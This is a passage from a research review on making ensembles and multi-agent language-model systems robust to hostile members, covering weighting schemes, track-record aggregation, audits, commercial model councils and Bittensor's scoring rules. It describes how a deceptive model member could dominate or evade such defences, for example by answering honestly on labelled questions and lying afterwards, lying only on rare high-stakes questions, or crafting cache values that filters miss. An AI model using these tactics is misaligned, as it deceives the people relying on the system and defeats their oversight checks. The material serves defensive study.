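*Among Us* describes its method as averaging logits. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the software library used for the experiments, describes the corresponding method as averaging probabilities. The difference hardly matters when a model is merely wrong, but it could determine the result when a model produces extreme logits.

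The closest test with language models comes from research on proving who owns a model. A developer can train a model to give a secret reply to a trigger phrase, which later helps prove that a copy is stolen. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a thief could hide this reply by combining the stolen model with two others. The secret reply is like a hostile member's output in an ensemble, because one model strongly favours it and the others don't.

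Averaging the three models' probabilities hid the reply every time in some combinations but only 0% to 50% of the time in others, so one third of the weight was often enough to control the output. The trigger phrase may leave the other models uncertain. If the marked model gives one token 99%, that token averages at least 33%. If the other two models both give 45% to the same alternative token, it averages only about 30% and loses.

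Fu and colleagues also tested a filter that compares the 20 most likely tokens from each model and keeps those on at least two lists. If two lists have no tokens in common, it keeps all the tokens from both. The filter suppressed the secret reply in every combination. It would give less protection against a plausible wrong answer, since "Saturn" would probably be on every model's list for the planet question.

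An average can withstand random wrong answers and still fail against answers chosen to exploit it. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, trained a model on the averaged predictions of 20 image classifiers, nine of them hostile. Accuracy on one set of images was 80.2% with honest classifiers and 76.9% when the hostile ones chose labels at random. It fell to 54.6% when they put all their probability on the label that the honest classifiers considered least likely, and to 45.9% when they chose the label least similar to the honest answer. Nearly half the classifiers were hostile, so one hostile member in six would do less damage than these figures show.

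Replacing the average with a geometric median raised accuracy under the two stronger attacks to 75.0% and 71.2%. ExpGuard, a method that also reduces the weight of classifiers whose predictions keep differing from the rest, reached 77.4% and 79.2%. When the attackers adapted by keeping their predictions within the range of the honest ones, ExpGuard's accuracy on a harder set of images fell from 57.2% and 62.1% under the two original attacks to 49.3% and 46.4%.

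Voting on each token gives a firmer guarantee. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) train each member on a separate part of the data, and each member casts one vote for the next token. If the winning token leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, no k members can change the result by switching their votes. With nine members and a vote of seven to two, the lead is five, so no two members can change the result. In tests with hidden triggers, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. A guarantee for a whole answer must also account for the effect of a changed token on all later ones, and every member has to run for every token.

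In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the limits on probabilities to protect a model that reads documents. The model reads the passages in separate groups, and one version of the method combines the next-token probabilities from each group. On one set of questions, the defence guaranteed a correct answer to 38% of the questions, whatever a limited number of corrupted passages contained. Without corruption, accuracy was 71%.

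### Giving less weight to disagreement

*Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoRE, which reduces the weight of tokens and models that disagree with the rest. It is designed for accidental errors, especially errors in matching one model's tokens to another's. In one example, the system matched the ending "rine" of "epinephrine" to the wrong token, and the plain average continued the word incorrectly.

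CoRE starts with the plain average of the models' probabilities. It then gives each model a consistency score for every token:

consistency = exp(−|model's probability − average probability| ÷ 0.5).

A token on which the model matches the average scores 1, and larger differences score less. One model serves as the main model, and CoRE multiplies the other models' token probabilities by these scores. It also weights each model in proportion to

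(sum of its consistency scores) ÷ (entropy of its probabilities).

Since low entropy means high confidence, this weight favours models that are both confident and close to the average.

Across six benchmarks and four ways of matching tokens, CoRE improved the average score by 1.3 points with two models and 2.8 points with three. With three models, the gain ranged from 0.5 to 6.4 points depending on the matching method. When Zeng and colleagues introduced increasing error into the token matching, the ordinary ensembles lost 4.3 points on average and CoRE lost 0.4. With random noise in the probabilities, the ordinary ensembles lost 2.6 points and CoRE lost 0.5.

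None of these tests included a hostile member, and dividing by entropy could give such a member a large advantage. As a member approaches certainty, its entropy approaches zero and its weight before normalisation grows without limit. In the earlier planet example, A and B put 70% on "Jupiter", C puts 99% on "Saturn", and the plain average picks "Saturn". If A is the main model and only these two words are counted, CoRE without the entropy term gives "Jupiter" 61%. Adding the entropy term makes C's weight about seven times A's, and "Saturn" wins with 73%.

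When Zeng and colleagues removed the entropy term, CoRE's scores fell by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, and it still did better than the ordinary ensembles. A designer who expects hostile members could therefore drop the term with little loss in performance. The main model must still be trustworthy, because CoRE does not filter its tokens.

### When the outlier is right

Like the filters that discard outliers, CoRE can penalise an honest member when it is the only one with the right answer. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) measured how often a group depends on such a member. Their system divided the evidence among specialist models. Each specialist sent a coordinator a short statement and its key-value cache, the internal numbers that a model stores about the text it has processed.

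With these internal numbers, the coordinator gave the exact answer to 33.8% of 65 questions, compared with 23.1% when it received only text. In a further test that removed specialists, 10 of 21 correct answers became wrong without one particular specialist.

A language model that checked the written statements was also poor at telling liars from honest specialists. With one liar per question, it rejected 33 of 65 liars (51%) and 89 of 188 honest specialists (47%). Using this check lowered accuracy from 23.1% to 20.0%, partly because rejecting an honest specialist also removed its evidence.

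A hostile specialist could also dominate the answer through its stored internal values. Multiplying some of these values by eight cut accuracy from 32.3% to zero. A filter for unusually large values caught this on all 65 questions without rejecting any honest specialist, and accuracy rose to 38.5%. But when an attacker with full access to the coordinator's model optimised the values while keeping their size normal, accuracy fell to 7.7% and the filter detected none of the changes. Changes optimised on other questions did much less damage, so this attack depended on detailed access.

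### Excluding suspicious members

Yang, Ding and colleagues tried to remove the hostile member before it could affect the answer. Their supervisor-free methods use only the system's own routers and members. The language-model router picks at random between its two highest-ranked members, and the graph router uses its second choice when confidence in its first is low. Before exchanging text, the members of the debate and feedback systems vote on which member to exclude.

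The supervisor-based methods use an outside model to score each member's initial output and exclude the members with the lowest scores. The supervisor was either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct acting as a judge or a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer.

The table shows average scores on five of the datasets with the steered model as the hostile member.

| Way of combining | Honest members only | No defence | Supervisor-free | Judge | Reward model |
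|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model router | 56.5 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 57.0 | 55.2 |
| Graph router | 54.4 | 30.9 | 50.2 | 54.9 | 54.6 |
| Debate | 50.9 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| Feedback | 45.2 | 40.6 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 51.0 |

Across these tests and similar ones with the reinforcement-learning model, Yang, Ding and colleagues report that the supervisor-based methods recovered 96.8% of the original performance on average. The supervisor-free methods recovered about 4.5 percentage points less and barely helped the language-model router, which could still choose the hostile member at random.

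In the debate and feedback systems, exclusion raised scores above those of the honest groups. Removing poor answers may help even when they come from honest members, so the recovery rates do not measure how reliably the methods identify the hostile member.

Recovery was weakest on CocoNot, which tests whether models decline requests they should not fulfil. Recovery there averaged 89.2% and was about 75% in the worst case. With the steered model, the graph router's CocoNot score fell from 61.3% to 16.8%, and none of the three methods raised it above 49.2%.

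The steered model got almost everything wrong, so its answers were easy to mark down. A hostile member could instead use one of the attacks on judges described earlier, and the system might then exclude an honest member. Yang, Ding and colleagues did not test such an attacker, nor did they test exclusion with averaged token scores or merged models.

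## Experiments with weights learned from each member's track record

The exclusion methods in *Among Us* judged each member by its answer to the current question, so they work only if a hostile answer looks bad. An aggregator can instead rely on how often a member has been right before, which a persuasive argument or a false confidence report cannot change. Stan and Napoletano, whose three-model debating panel was the earlier example of capped weights, ran the most detailed test of this approach against hostile members.

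### From test questions to weights

The aggregator tests the members on questions with known answers and weights each member by the log-odds of its share of right answers. On two-answer questions, a member that is right 65% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, while one that is right only 18% of the time gets ln(0.18/0.82) = −1.52. The second weight is negative because the member is usually wrong, so its vote is evidence for the other answer.

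Suppose A has a reliability of 65% and answers Jupiter, while B and C are hostile, each have a reliability of 18%, and answer Saturn. Jupiter's total is 0.62 and Saturn's is −3.03, so Jupiter wins with one vote against two. If the members err independently, Jupiter has a 97% chance of being right.

With more options, a member has to be worse than random choice to get a negative weight. The general formula in *Beyond Majority Voting*, which the paper calls Optimal Weight, is

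weight = ln[(K − 1)x ÷ (1 − x)],

where K is the number of options and x is the member's accuracy. With four options, an accuracy of 18% gives a weight of only −0.42. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong is less useful when three others remain.

Stan and Napoletano found that about 25 labelled questions brought most methods close to the accuracy they reached with hundreds, though they tested this only with honest members. A test this short is more likely to give the correct sign to the weight of a very unreliable member than to that of a moderately good one. A member with a true reliability of 18% would almost never get more than half of the 25 questions right, so its weight would almost always be negative, as it should be. An honest member with a reliability of 65% would get fewer than half right about 6% of the time and wrongly receive a negative weight.

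### Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation

Stan and Napoletano published a method called Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation (BDA) in October 2026. The members debate for three rounds, and BDA uses only the record of who proposed, conceded to or challenged each answer, not their arguments or stated confidence. It counts proposals and concessions as support for an answer and challenges as opposition.

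On the labelled questions, BDA calculates the share r of each member's moves that favoured the right answer. It then adjusts this figure before computing any weights:

μ = b + κ(r − average r of all members),

with μ kept between 0.05 and 0.95. The base b is slightly above one half, and κ controls how much the differences between members count. The system chooses both by testing different values on labelled questions. This adjustment pulls some estimates towards one half but can push others away from it. In one example with b = 0.52 and κ = 1, two hostile members moved from 0.21 and 0.29 to 0.37 and 0.44, while the honest member moved from 0.60 to 0.75. Their weights became −0.55, −0.24 and 1.12.

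A member that makes several moves on one question does not get its full weight each time. On a two-answer question, its moves add

ln[B(α + c, β + d) ÷ B(α + d, β + c)]

to the log-odds of an answer. Here c is the number of moves favouring the answer, d is the number against it, and B is the beta function, a standard function in probability. The values α = μs and β = (1 − μ)s come from the member's adjusted reliability, and s sets how firmly BDA holds to that estimate. With a single move, the expression reduces to the familiar ln(μ/(1 − μ)).

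In the same example, the claim under debate was true. One hostile member made three moves against it and the other made one. The honest member supported the claim, switched sides under pressure, and then switched back. A plurality vote got the question wrong. Under BDA, the hostile members' moves added 1.18 and 0.24 to the log-odds that the claim was true, and the honest member's moves added 0.71, which gives a probability of 89%. Two thirds of the total log-odds came from the hostile members because BDA treated their opposition as evidence for the claim.

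A second version of BDA replaces the single reliability figure with a table for each member, showing how often it supports each answer when a given answer is correct. If a member usually answers "no" when the truth is "yes", the aggregator can use the table to treat its "no" as evidence for "yes". This matters most when there are more than two options, because a single figure shows that a member is usually wrong but not which of the other answers is likely to be correct.

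### One and two hostile members of three

The panel consisted of Gemma-3-27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1-nano. It answered 1,500 true-or-false questions, 300 medical research questions from PubMedQA with the options "yes", "no" and "maybe", and 500 four-option questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Stan and Napoletano ran everything three times.

The researchers gave the hostile members the right answer and instructed them to argue for a plausible wrong one while behaving like ordinary members. The hostile members' proposals were wrong 87% to 100% of the time, depending on the test. These members kept the same places on the panel for all questions, including those used to estimate reliability.

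The comparison included two other methods that learn from labelled questions. Stacking fits a logistic regression to the same counts of moves that BDA uses. A gated vote ignores members that did no better than chance on the labelled questions and counts the rest equally. The unsupervised method estimates reliability from agreement alone. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | True/false, no attack | True/false, one hostile | True/false, two hostile | PubMedQA, one | PubMedQA, two | MMLU, one | MMLU, two |
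|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 73.4 | 57.3 | 36.9 | 44.2 | 20.9 | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) | 71.8 | 56.1 | 48.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Unsupervised estimation | 65.9 | 66.4 | 17.8 | 56.4 | 28.2 | 77.4 | 0.1 |
| Gated vote | 72.6 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 59.6 | 57.0 | 76.7 | 68.3 |
| Stacking | 75.1 | 81.4 | 86.5 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 81.3 | 74.3 |
| BDA, one reliability figure | 75.1 | 79.4 | 73.4 | 60.8 | 47.1 | 73.3 | 69.8 |
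| BDA, error table | 75.8 | 81.2 | 89.2 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 75.2 | 72.1 |

Every method that learned each member's reliability from labelled questions did much better than plurality when two members were hostile. MoA did worse than plurality in two of the three tests with one hostile member, although the model that wrote its final answers was stronger than any panel member. This fits the MoA deception study, in which one hostile text often misled the final model.

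BDA with an error table answered 89.2% of true-or-false questions correctly with two hostile members and 75.8% with none. The hostile members had the right answer and consistently voted against it, so the aggregator could recover it by learning to reverse their votes. Real attackers often won't know the right answer, and their votes would then reveal less about it.

Stacking did best on MMLU. With one hostile member, it scored 81.3% against 75.2% for BDA's error table, and the gated vote and unsupervised estimation also beat BDA. This is probably because the error table relies on patterns in which answers a member hides. "Yes" and "no" mean the same thing on every PubMedQA question, but option A on one MMLU question is unrelated to option A on the next. When Stan and Napoletano shuffled the labels separately for each question, the error table's accuracy with two hostile members fell from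 84.0% to 74.0% on PubMedQA and barely changed on MMLU.

Two other methods do not use the panel's answers, so hostile panel members could not affect them. In ArgLLMs, one model builds arguments for and against each answer and another scores them. It reached 78.8% on true-or-false questions, more than any panel-based method reached when no attack was present. Self-MoA, which combines several answers from one model, scored 73.6%. When the researchers put the same kind of attacker inside these systems, Self-MoA's accuracy collapsed and ArgLLMs lost 24 to 28 points.

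Stan and Napoletano used labelled questions to adjust the plurality vote's confidence. This brought its calibration error close to zero, even with two hostile members, but the vote still chose the right answer only 36.9% of the time.

### First answers against full debates

Debate usually weakened the defence. Stan and Napoletano repeated the analysis using only the answers members gave before reading one another's responses, and accuracy was higher in 11 of 12 comparisons. With two hostile members and true-or-false questions, BDA with one reliability figure scored 93.3% on the first answers and 73.6% on the full debates. A plurality vote on the same first answers scored 36.9%, so the weights alone added about 56 percentage points.

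The later rounds did harm because the hostile members persuaded the honest ones. On PubMedQA, honest members switched to the attackers' answer 18.6% of the time with one hostile member and 35.3% with two. Without an attack, the debates changed BDA's decision on 353 of 4,500 true-or-false questions, correcting 185 wrong answers and replacing 168 right ones with wrong ones. A system like this one would therefore lose little accuracy by skipping the debate and weighting the first answers, although the debates helped more on questions with more options.

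In full debates, a member can also gain influence by repeating itself. In an early version of the experiment, hostile members proposed their answer again in every round, so they made about 2.9 moves per question, while honest members made one. When each move counted as a vote, plurality accuracy fell to 29%. An aggregator can prevent this by allowing each member one vote.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

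The unsupervised method in the table comes from Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979 for combining the judgments of human observers. Like Rozza and colleagues' procedure, it alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the members' reliability. When there are two possible answers, hostile members can exploit a symmetry in the method.

Suppose A answers Jupiter, and B and C answer Saturn. If Jupiter is right, A's reliability is 65%, and B and C each have a reliability of 18%, the probability of these votes is 0.65 × 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.44. The probability is the same if Saturn is right, A's reliability is 35%, and B and C each have a reliability of 82%. Switching which answer is assumed correct on every question, and replacing every reliability with one minus itself, always fits the votes equally well, so we cannot tell which explanation is true by adding more unlabelled questions.

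The procedure starts by assuming that the majority is usually right. When two of the three members were hostile, it concluded that the attackers were reliable and scored 17.8% on true-or-false questions. In one of the three runs it scored 17.5%, while the opposite conclusion would have scored 82.5%. A few labelled questions would be enough to choose between the two conclusions. If each question supports the correct one 82.5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five questions would support it about 96% of the time.

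The 0.1% score on MMLU has a different cause, because the exact symmetry disappears with more than two options. On MMLU, the method adopted the attackers' shared view, and its answer matched a hostile member's vote in all 1,500 trials.

With a small panel, the method can do badly even without an attack. On the true-or-false questions, it gave one honest member a reliability of 99.8% and followed it every time, which made the combined answer less accurate than a plurality vote. More members may help. A separate problem, described in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), is that Dawid and Skene's model assumes that members err independently, whereas language models share training data, architectures and prompts. *AGORA* (2026) combines judges' scores without labels and needs far fewer items than Dawid and Skene's method, but it still inherits any bias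 that all the judges share.

Attackers can also tailor their answers to this kind of estimation. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) treats the attack as an optimisation problem, in which hostile workers choose the answers that cause the largest error on selected items. It finds that methods that weight workers by estimated reliability are vulnerable. The workers in that study were not language models, but the weighting works the same way.

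### Patterns of agreement

*Beyond Majority Voting* proposes another method that doesn't need known answers, Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), which is based on how often each pair of members agrees. ISP counts the votes for each answer, subtracts an expected number, and picks the answer with the largest surplus. It calculates the expected number for each member from how that member usually votes when the others give answers different from the ones they have just given.

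For example, suppose A and B are always right and C and D guess between two answers. A and B vote for Jupiter, and C and D vote for Saturn. In earlier votes, A and B always agreed with each other, while C and D agreed with everyone about half the time. The expected number of votes is 1.67 for Jupiter and 2.33 for Saturn, so Jupiter gets 0.33 more votes than expected and wins under ISP. A plurality vote would break the tie at random. Over many questions, plurality would be right seven times in eight, and ISP would be right every time.

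The same information can be used to estimate each member's accuracy for the Optimal Weight formula. One variant, OW-L, finds the accuracies that best explain the observed agreement between members. Another, OW-I, treats ISP's answers as correct and measures each member's accuracy against them.

| Questions | Plurality vote | ISP | Optimal Weight, both variants | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
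| UltraFeedback (preferred answers) | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN (health programme dropouts) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

These results are for four strong models. OW-L beat plurality in 47 of 48 combinations of models and datasets. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models gave the same wrong answer, plurality scored 17.2%, ISP 18.7% and Optimal Weight 24.8%, so shared errors remained hard to correct.

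None of these experiments included a hostile member, and the theory assumes that every member does at least as well as random choice. The paper suggests excluding any that do worse, but identifying them requires known answers or other outside evidence. If A and B colluded in the example above by always giving the same wrong answer, the pattern of agreement would be identical and ISP would choose their answer every time. With one member that is always wrong and two that are each right 70% of the time, ISP's formula does no better than a plurality vote on two-answer questions.

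### Ratings from a judge or from other members

A system without an answer key can also have a language model rate the members' work. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, gave each of five members a credibility score that started at 0.5. After each question, a judge rated the group's final answer from −1 to 1 and estimated how much each member had contributed to it. The system then updated each score:

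new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × rating).

With a learning rate of 0.1, a member's score would drop from 0.50 to 0.47 if it supplied 60% of a completely wrong answer. Another model read the members' outputs together with their scores and wrote the final answer.

Three of the five members had instructions to introduce subtle errors. On GSM8K, showing the scores to the final model raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% with members based on Qwen2.5-7B. A majority vote did even better, partly because the hostile members sometimes switched to the right answer during discussion. On mathematics and statistics questions from MMLU, the scores worked better than a majority vote. Accuracy stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five members were hostile, but random guessing among four options would score 25%.

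The scores depend on the quality of the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 54% in the Qwen2.5 group. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge good enough to produce reliable scores might do better answering the questions itself. They did not test attackers that adapt to the scoring. A hostile member could use any of the attacks on judges described earlier to gain undeserved credibility, which would carry over to later questions.

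In other designs, the members rate one another. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which one member proposes an answer and the others vote on it. The proposer gives each member a weight based on the quality of its last response and how trustworthy the member seems. The answer passes if members with more than two thirds of the total weight approve it.

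The evaluation included no hostile language model. Fifteen volunteers rated the quality of ten models, and Luo and colleagues drew the trust values from a normal distribution. They measured security as the probability of reaching two-thirds approval, regardless of whether the approved answer was right. This probability rose when trust was more unequal, because a few members then held enough weight to approve an answer. The same inequality would let a hostile member with a high rating dominate the group.

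*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) lowers the weight of evaluators whose scores deviate from the others'. This should help against a lone dishonest evaluator, but it also penalises an honest one when most of the others are wrong.

### Members that change their behaviour

A track record predicts a member's future answers only if the member keeps behaving as before. Stan and Napoletano tested what happens when two hostile members answer honestly on all the labelled questions and attack afterwards. BDA's accuracy fell to 17%, compared with 37% for a plurality vote, because the attackers' honest answers had earned them high weights. Abedini and colleagues found the same problem with fixed trust scores in debates.

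A hostile member can also be wrong only some of the time. Stan and Napoletano simulated this by changing a share of two members' recorded moves. BDA with one reliability figure scored 75.1% with no changes, 68.4% when 40% of the moves were wrong, and 91.5% when all of them were. The aggregator can reverse the answers of an attacker that is always wrong, but this doesn't help when the attacker's reliability is near 50%, so an attacker that is wrong only some of the time does more damage.

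If two randomly chosen members are hostile on each question, every member ends up with a similar track record. When the hostile members were always wrong, BDA with one reliability figure per member scored 30.4%. BDA with an error table scored 81.1%, because the table showed that the whole panel was usually wrong, which allowed BDA to reverse the panel's answers. When the hostile members were wrong on 40% of their moves, both versions scored between 55% and 56%, about the same as plurality. An attacker who controls only one member cannot switch between members in this way, but a similar problem could arise if a system does not track which model wrote which answer.

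The third change is in which wrong answers a member gives. The researchers estimated reliability when hostile members chose the most defensible wrong answer, then tested the system when they chose a random one, and vice versa. BDA's error table scored between 52.8% and 57.8% after these changes. It had reached 84.2% on PubMedQA when the hostile members kept choosing defensible answers. Stacking fell as low as 31.9% on MMLU. BDA with one reliability figure was steadier, at 53.1% to 70.8%, because it depends only on how often a member is wrong.

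None of these tests covers a member that lies only on a few important questions. Suppose C lies on one question in fifty and is right on 95% of the rest. Its measured accuracy is about 93%, which gives it a log-odds weight of 2.6. A and B, at 70% each, have a combined weight of 1.7, so C decides every question on which it lies. BDA's adjustment could make this worse. With the settings from the earlier example, C's high score raises the panel's average so much that A and B receive negative weights. Testing other settings on labelled questions might avoid this.

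### Refitting, monitoring, caps and audits

**Refitting.** A system can respond to a change in behaviour by continuing to update the weights. In Stan and Napoletano's delayed attack, BDA with one reliability figure recovered to 45% accuracy once a fifth of the labelled questions came from after the change, and to 63% once two fifths did. With the error table, accuracy was only 26% after a fifth, but it reached 90% when all the labelled questions came from after the change. If a system keeps its latest 100 labelled questions and checks one answer in ten, replacing a fifth of that record takes 200 questions, during which the attackers have considerable influence.

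*DynaTrust* (2026) also updates trust over time to defend against members that turn hostile. It weights votes by both trust and confidence, which could bring back the problem of false reports if members report their own confidence.

A patient attacker can also exploit the weight updates. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies an aggregator with one honest and one hostile member. After every question, the aggregator learns the right answer, multiplies the weight of any member that was wrong by a fixed factor, and rescales the weights. The setting comes from *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020). If the hostile member must plan all its lies in advance, the aggregator's long-run error is no worse than the honest member's.

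A hostile member that can react to events does better by lying when its weight is high, then telling the truth until a mistake by the honest member restores its weight. If the honest member is right 80% of the time, the weights start equal, and each mistake halves a member's weight before rescaling, this strategy raises the long-run error from 20% to about 22.7%. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can push it above 36%.

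They also prove that shrinking the penalties over time brings the long-run error back to 20%. Over 10,000 questions, the hostile member can then add at most about 118 errors, or 1.2 percentage points. But this limit applies to the total, so all of those errors could still fall on the most important questions.

**Monitoring.** Stan and Napoletano compare each member's error table with an earlier one and measure how much the probabilities have changed. Random variation between two honest periods produced a difference of 0.033. When a fifth of the new period came from after the attack began, the difference was 0.074, a clear warning. When only a tenth did, the difference was 0.036, which is easy to miss. The measure also detected the change in which wrong answers the attackers chose. After a warning, the system can collect more labels and switch to the version of BDA with one reliability figure,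 which recovers faster. This check also needs known answers, so it cannot give a warning until some of the new answers have been checked.

**Caps.** Capping reliability at 80% works like the earlier caps on stated confidence. It lets two honest members with 70% reliability outvote a hostile member with an excellent record. Negative weights also need a limit. Suppose C deliberately fails the test and gets a weight of −1.52, while A and B each have a weight of 0.62. If all three vote for Jupiter, its total is 0.62 + 0.62 − 1.52 = −0.28. Saturn then wins with no votes, because its total is zero. Stan and Napoletano did not test this attack.

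Setting negative weights to zero prevents this but gives up the benefit of reversing a consistent liar's votes. The gated vote, which also excludes bad members instead of reversing their votes, scored 66.1% on true-or-false questions with two hostile members, compared with 89.2% for BDA's error table. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) similarly found that, when judges were honest but unreliable, a small number of labels usually helped more when used to calibrate the whole panel than when used to remove its weaker members.

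A hostile member could recognise a separate set of test questions and behave well only on those. With random audits, the system instead chooses which real answers to check after the members have submitted them, so no member can know when to be honest. Audits of this kind undid much of the harm in Abedini and colleagues' debates.

Audits are much weaker against rare lies. If C lies on 20 of 1,000 questions and the system checks one answer in ten, it will find about two of the lies, and these will look like ordinary mistakes. It would help to check more of the high-stakes questions and any question where one trusted member overturns the majority. C's record would still look excellent, so the system would be relying on the check itself for those questions.

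## What is known from systems in use

In the experiments, the researchers put the hostile member into the system themselves. Whether a real system could acquire one depends on who chooses its models. Some companies choose the models themselves and sell the combined answer, while some open networks let anyone connect a model and pay that person according to the model's scores.

### Commercial products

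Perplexity, an AI search company, sells a feature called Model Council. As Castellano explains in *What is Model Council?*, it sends each question to three models, for example GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Another model, the synthesizer, reads the three outputs and writes one answer that shows where they agree and where they differ. This is close to a Mixture-of-Agents system with a single layer of proposers.

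In March 2026, Microsoft described a similar feature for Researcher, a tool in its Copilot assistant. A model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each write a full report, and a judge model summarises the main findings and disagreements. Microsoft keeps both reports next to the summary, so a user can check whether it represents them fairly. With only two models there is no majority, so a filter that discards the odd one out cannot work.

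Sup AI, a smaller product, weights text by confidence. According to Mueller in *Sup AI*, it draws on 339 models, measures the entropy of each segment of their answers, and gives low-entropy segments more weight. It scored 52.15% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, 7.41 points above the best single model. Its founder, posting as supai in *Show HN*, says that the entropy comes from the models' token probabilities and that different models often make different mistakes. As with CoRE's entropy term, a model that is almost certain of a false statement could get much more weight than the others unless Sup AI limits the increase.

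An outsider cannot simply add a model to Perplexity's or Microsoft's product. To control one of the models, an attacker would have to corrupt a large developer's model or break into the system that runs it. It would be easier to put false information on a web page that only one of the models reads. Microsoft presents it as an advantage that each model may find facts and sources the other missed, but for the same reason a false page can end up in only one of the reports. That report could affect the summary much as one from a corrupted model would, even though nobody has tampered with the model that wrote it.

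### Bittensor's scoring rule

Bittensor is an open network that pays for AI services in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, each with one kind of task and up to 256 participants. Miners do the task, usually by running a model, and validators score their work. Miners receive 41% of a subnet's new tokens, validators 41% and the subnet's owner 18%. TAO is worth about $3.4 billion in total, so people have good reason to look for weaknesses in the network.

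Bittensor's protocol combines the validators' scores, rather than the miners' outputs, and uses the result to decide who gets paid. The network is therefore a large public test of how to combine judges' scores when some judges may be dishonest. A validator's influence depends on its stake, the amount of TAO that it and its backers have committed, so a validator can buy influence without being accurate.

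Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out the calculation:

1. Each validator i gives each miner j a score Wᵢⱼ. Bittensor calls these scores weights, but the number that sets a validator's influence is Sᵢ, its share of the total stake.
2. For each miner, the system finds the consensus score Cⱼ. This is the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, meaning that they gave the miner that score or a higher one.
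3. It cuts every score above the consensus down to the consensus.
4. It adds up the remaining scores, counting each by stake: Rⱼ = Σ Sᵢ × min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ). Miners receive pay in proportion to R.
5. Each validator earns a share of the rewards linked to the miners it supported. If it scored a miner above the consensus, a penalty reduces its share. This share changes slowly, typically with 10% coming from the latest round and 90% from earlier ones.

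Bittensor sets the threshold in the second step at half the stake by default, and only the network's central governance can change it.

Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Validators with 60% of the stake gave at least 0.3, but only the third validator, with 25%, gave more than that, so the system cuts its score to 0.3. The miner's stake-weighted total is then 0.26 instead of 0.41. If the third validator held 51% of the stake, its 0.9 would become the consensus and the system would cut nothing.

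The rule cuts high scores but does not raise low ones. Suppose the validator with 25% of the stake gives zero to a miner that the others score at 0.3. The consensus stays at 0.3, but the miner's total falls from 0.3 to 0.225. The validator can cut one competitor's pay by almost a quarter this way, but if it did the same to every miner, the effect would cancel out when the system divides up the pay. The validator also gives up its own share of the rewards linked to the miner it targets, which is the deterrent Bittensor relies on.

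The design assumes that honest validators hold most of the stake, but a majority is not always enough for them to keep their share. Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants in which honest participants held 60% of the stake. To keep that share, they had to supply 60% of the useful work if validators on the same side gave identical scores. The requirement rose to 67% when scores varied by 20% around their average, and to 73% when they varied by 40%. Inflated scores are easier to hide when honest judges disagree, as they often do about written answers.

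### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined stakes on all 64 subnets active up to February 12, 2025. In more than half of them, fewer than 1% of the wallets held a majority of the stake. Most wallets belonged to miners, who do not score anyone, so this figure exaggerates the concentration among validators, who do the scoring. Still, the richest 1% of validators held about two thirds of the validators' stake in the typical subnet.

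These figures show that a few validators could have controlled the scores, but they don't show whether any did. A major upgrade the next day changed how the network values subnets, so the figures may no longer apply. Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile, much like the caps on confidence discussed earlier. Such a cap works only if large holders cannot split their stake among several wallets.

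### Copying the other judges

Some validators on Bittensor gained an advantage by copying other validators' scores rather than by giving false ones. Bittensor pays validators more when they agree with the consensus, and validators' scores used to be public immediately. A validator could therefore submit the stake-weighted median of everyone else's scores without evaluating anything itself. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators did this and earned more per token than any honest validator, because honest validators sometimes disagree with the consensus.

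Copying also makes it easier for one validator to control the panel's answer. Suppose validators with 60% of the stake copy the median of the other 40%. A single validator with slightly more than 20% of the total stake then controls that median, and the copiers' stake gives its answer a majority.

Bittensor responded by encrypting scores and revealing them only after a delay, so that copiers can copy only old scores. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates one version of this system to December 2024. Collecting votes before a debate follows the same principle. However, Bittensor acknowledges that the delay does not help if miners' performance hardly changes, because the old scores are still accurate.

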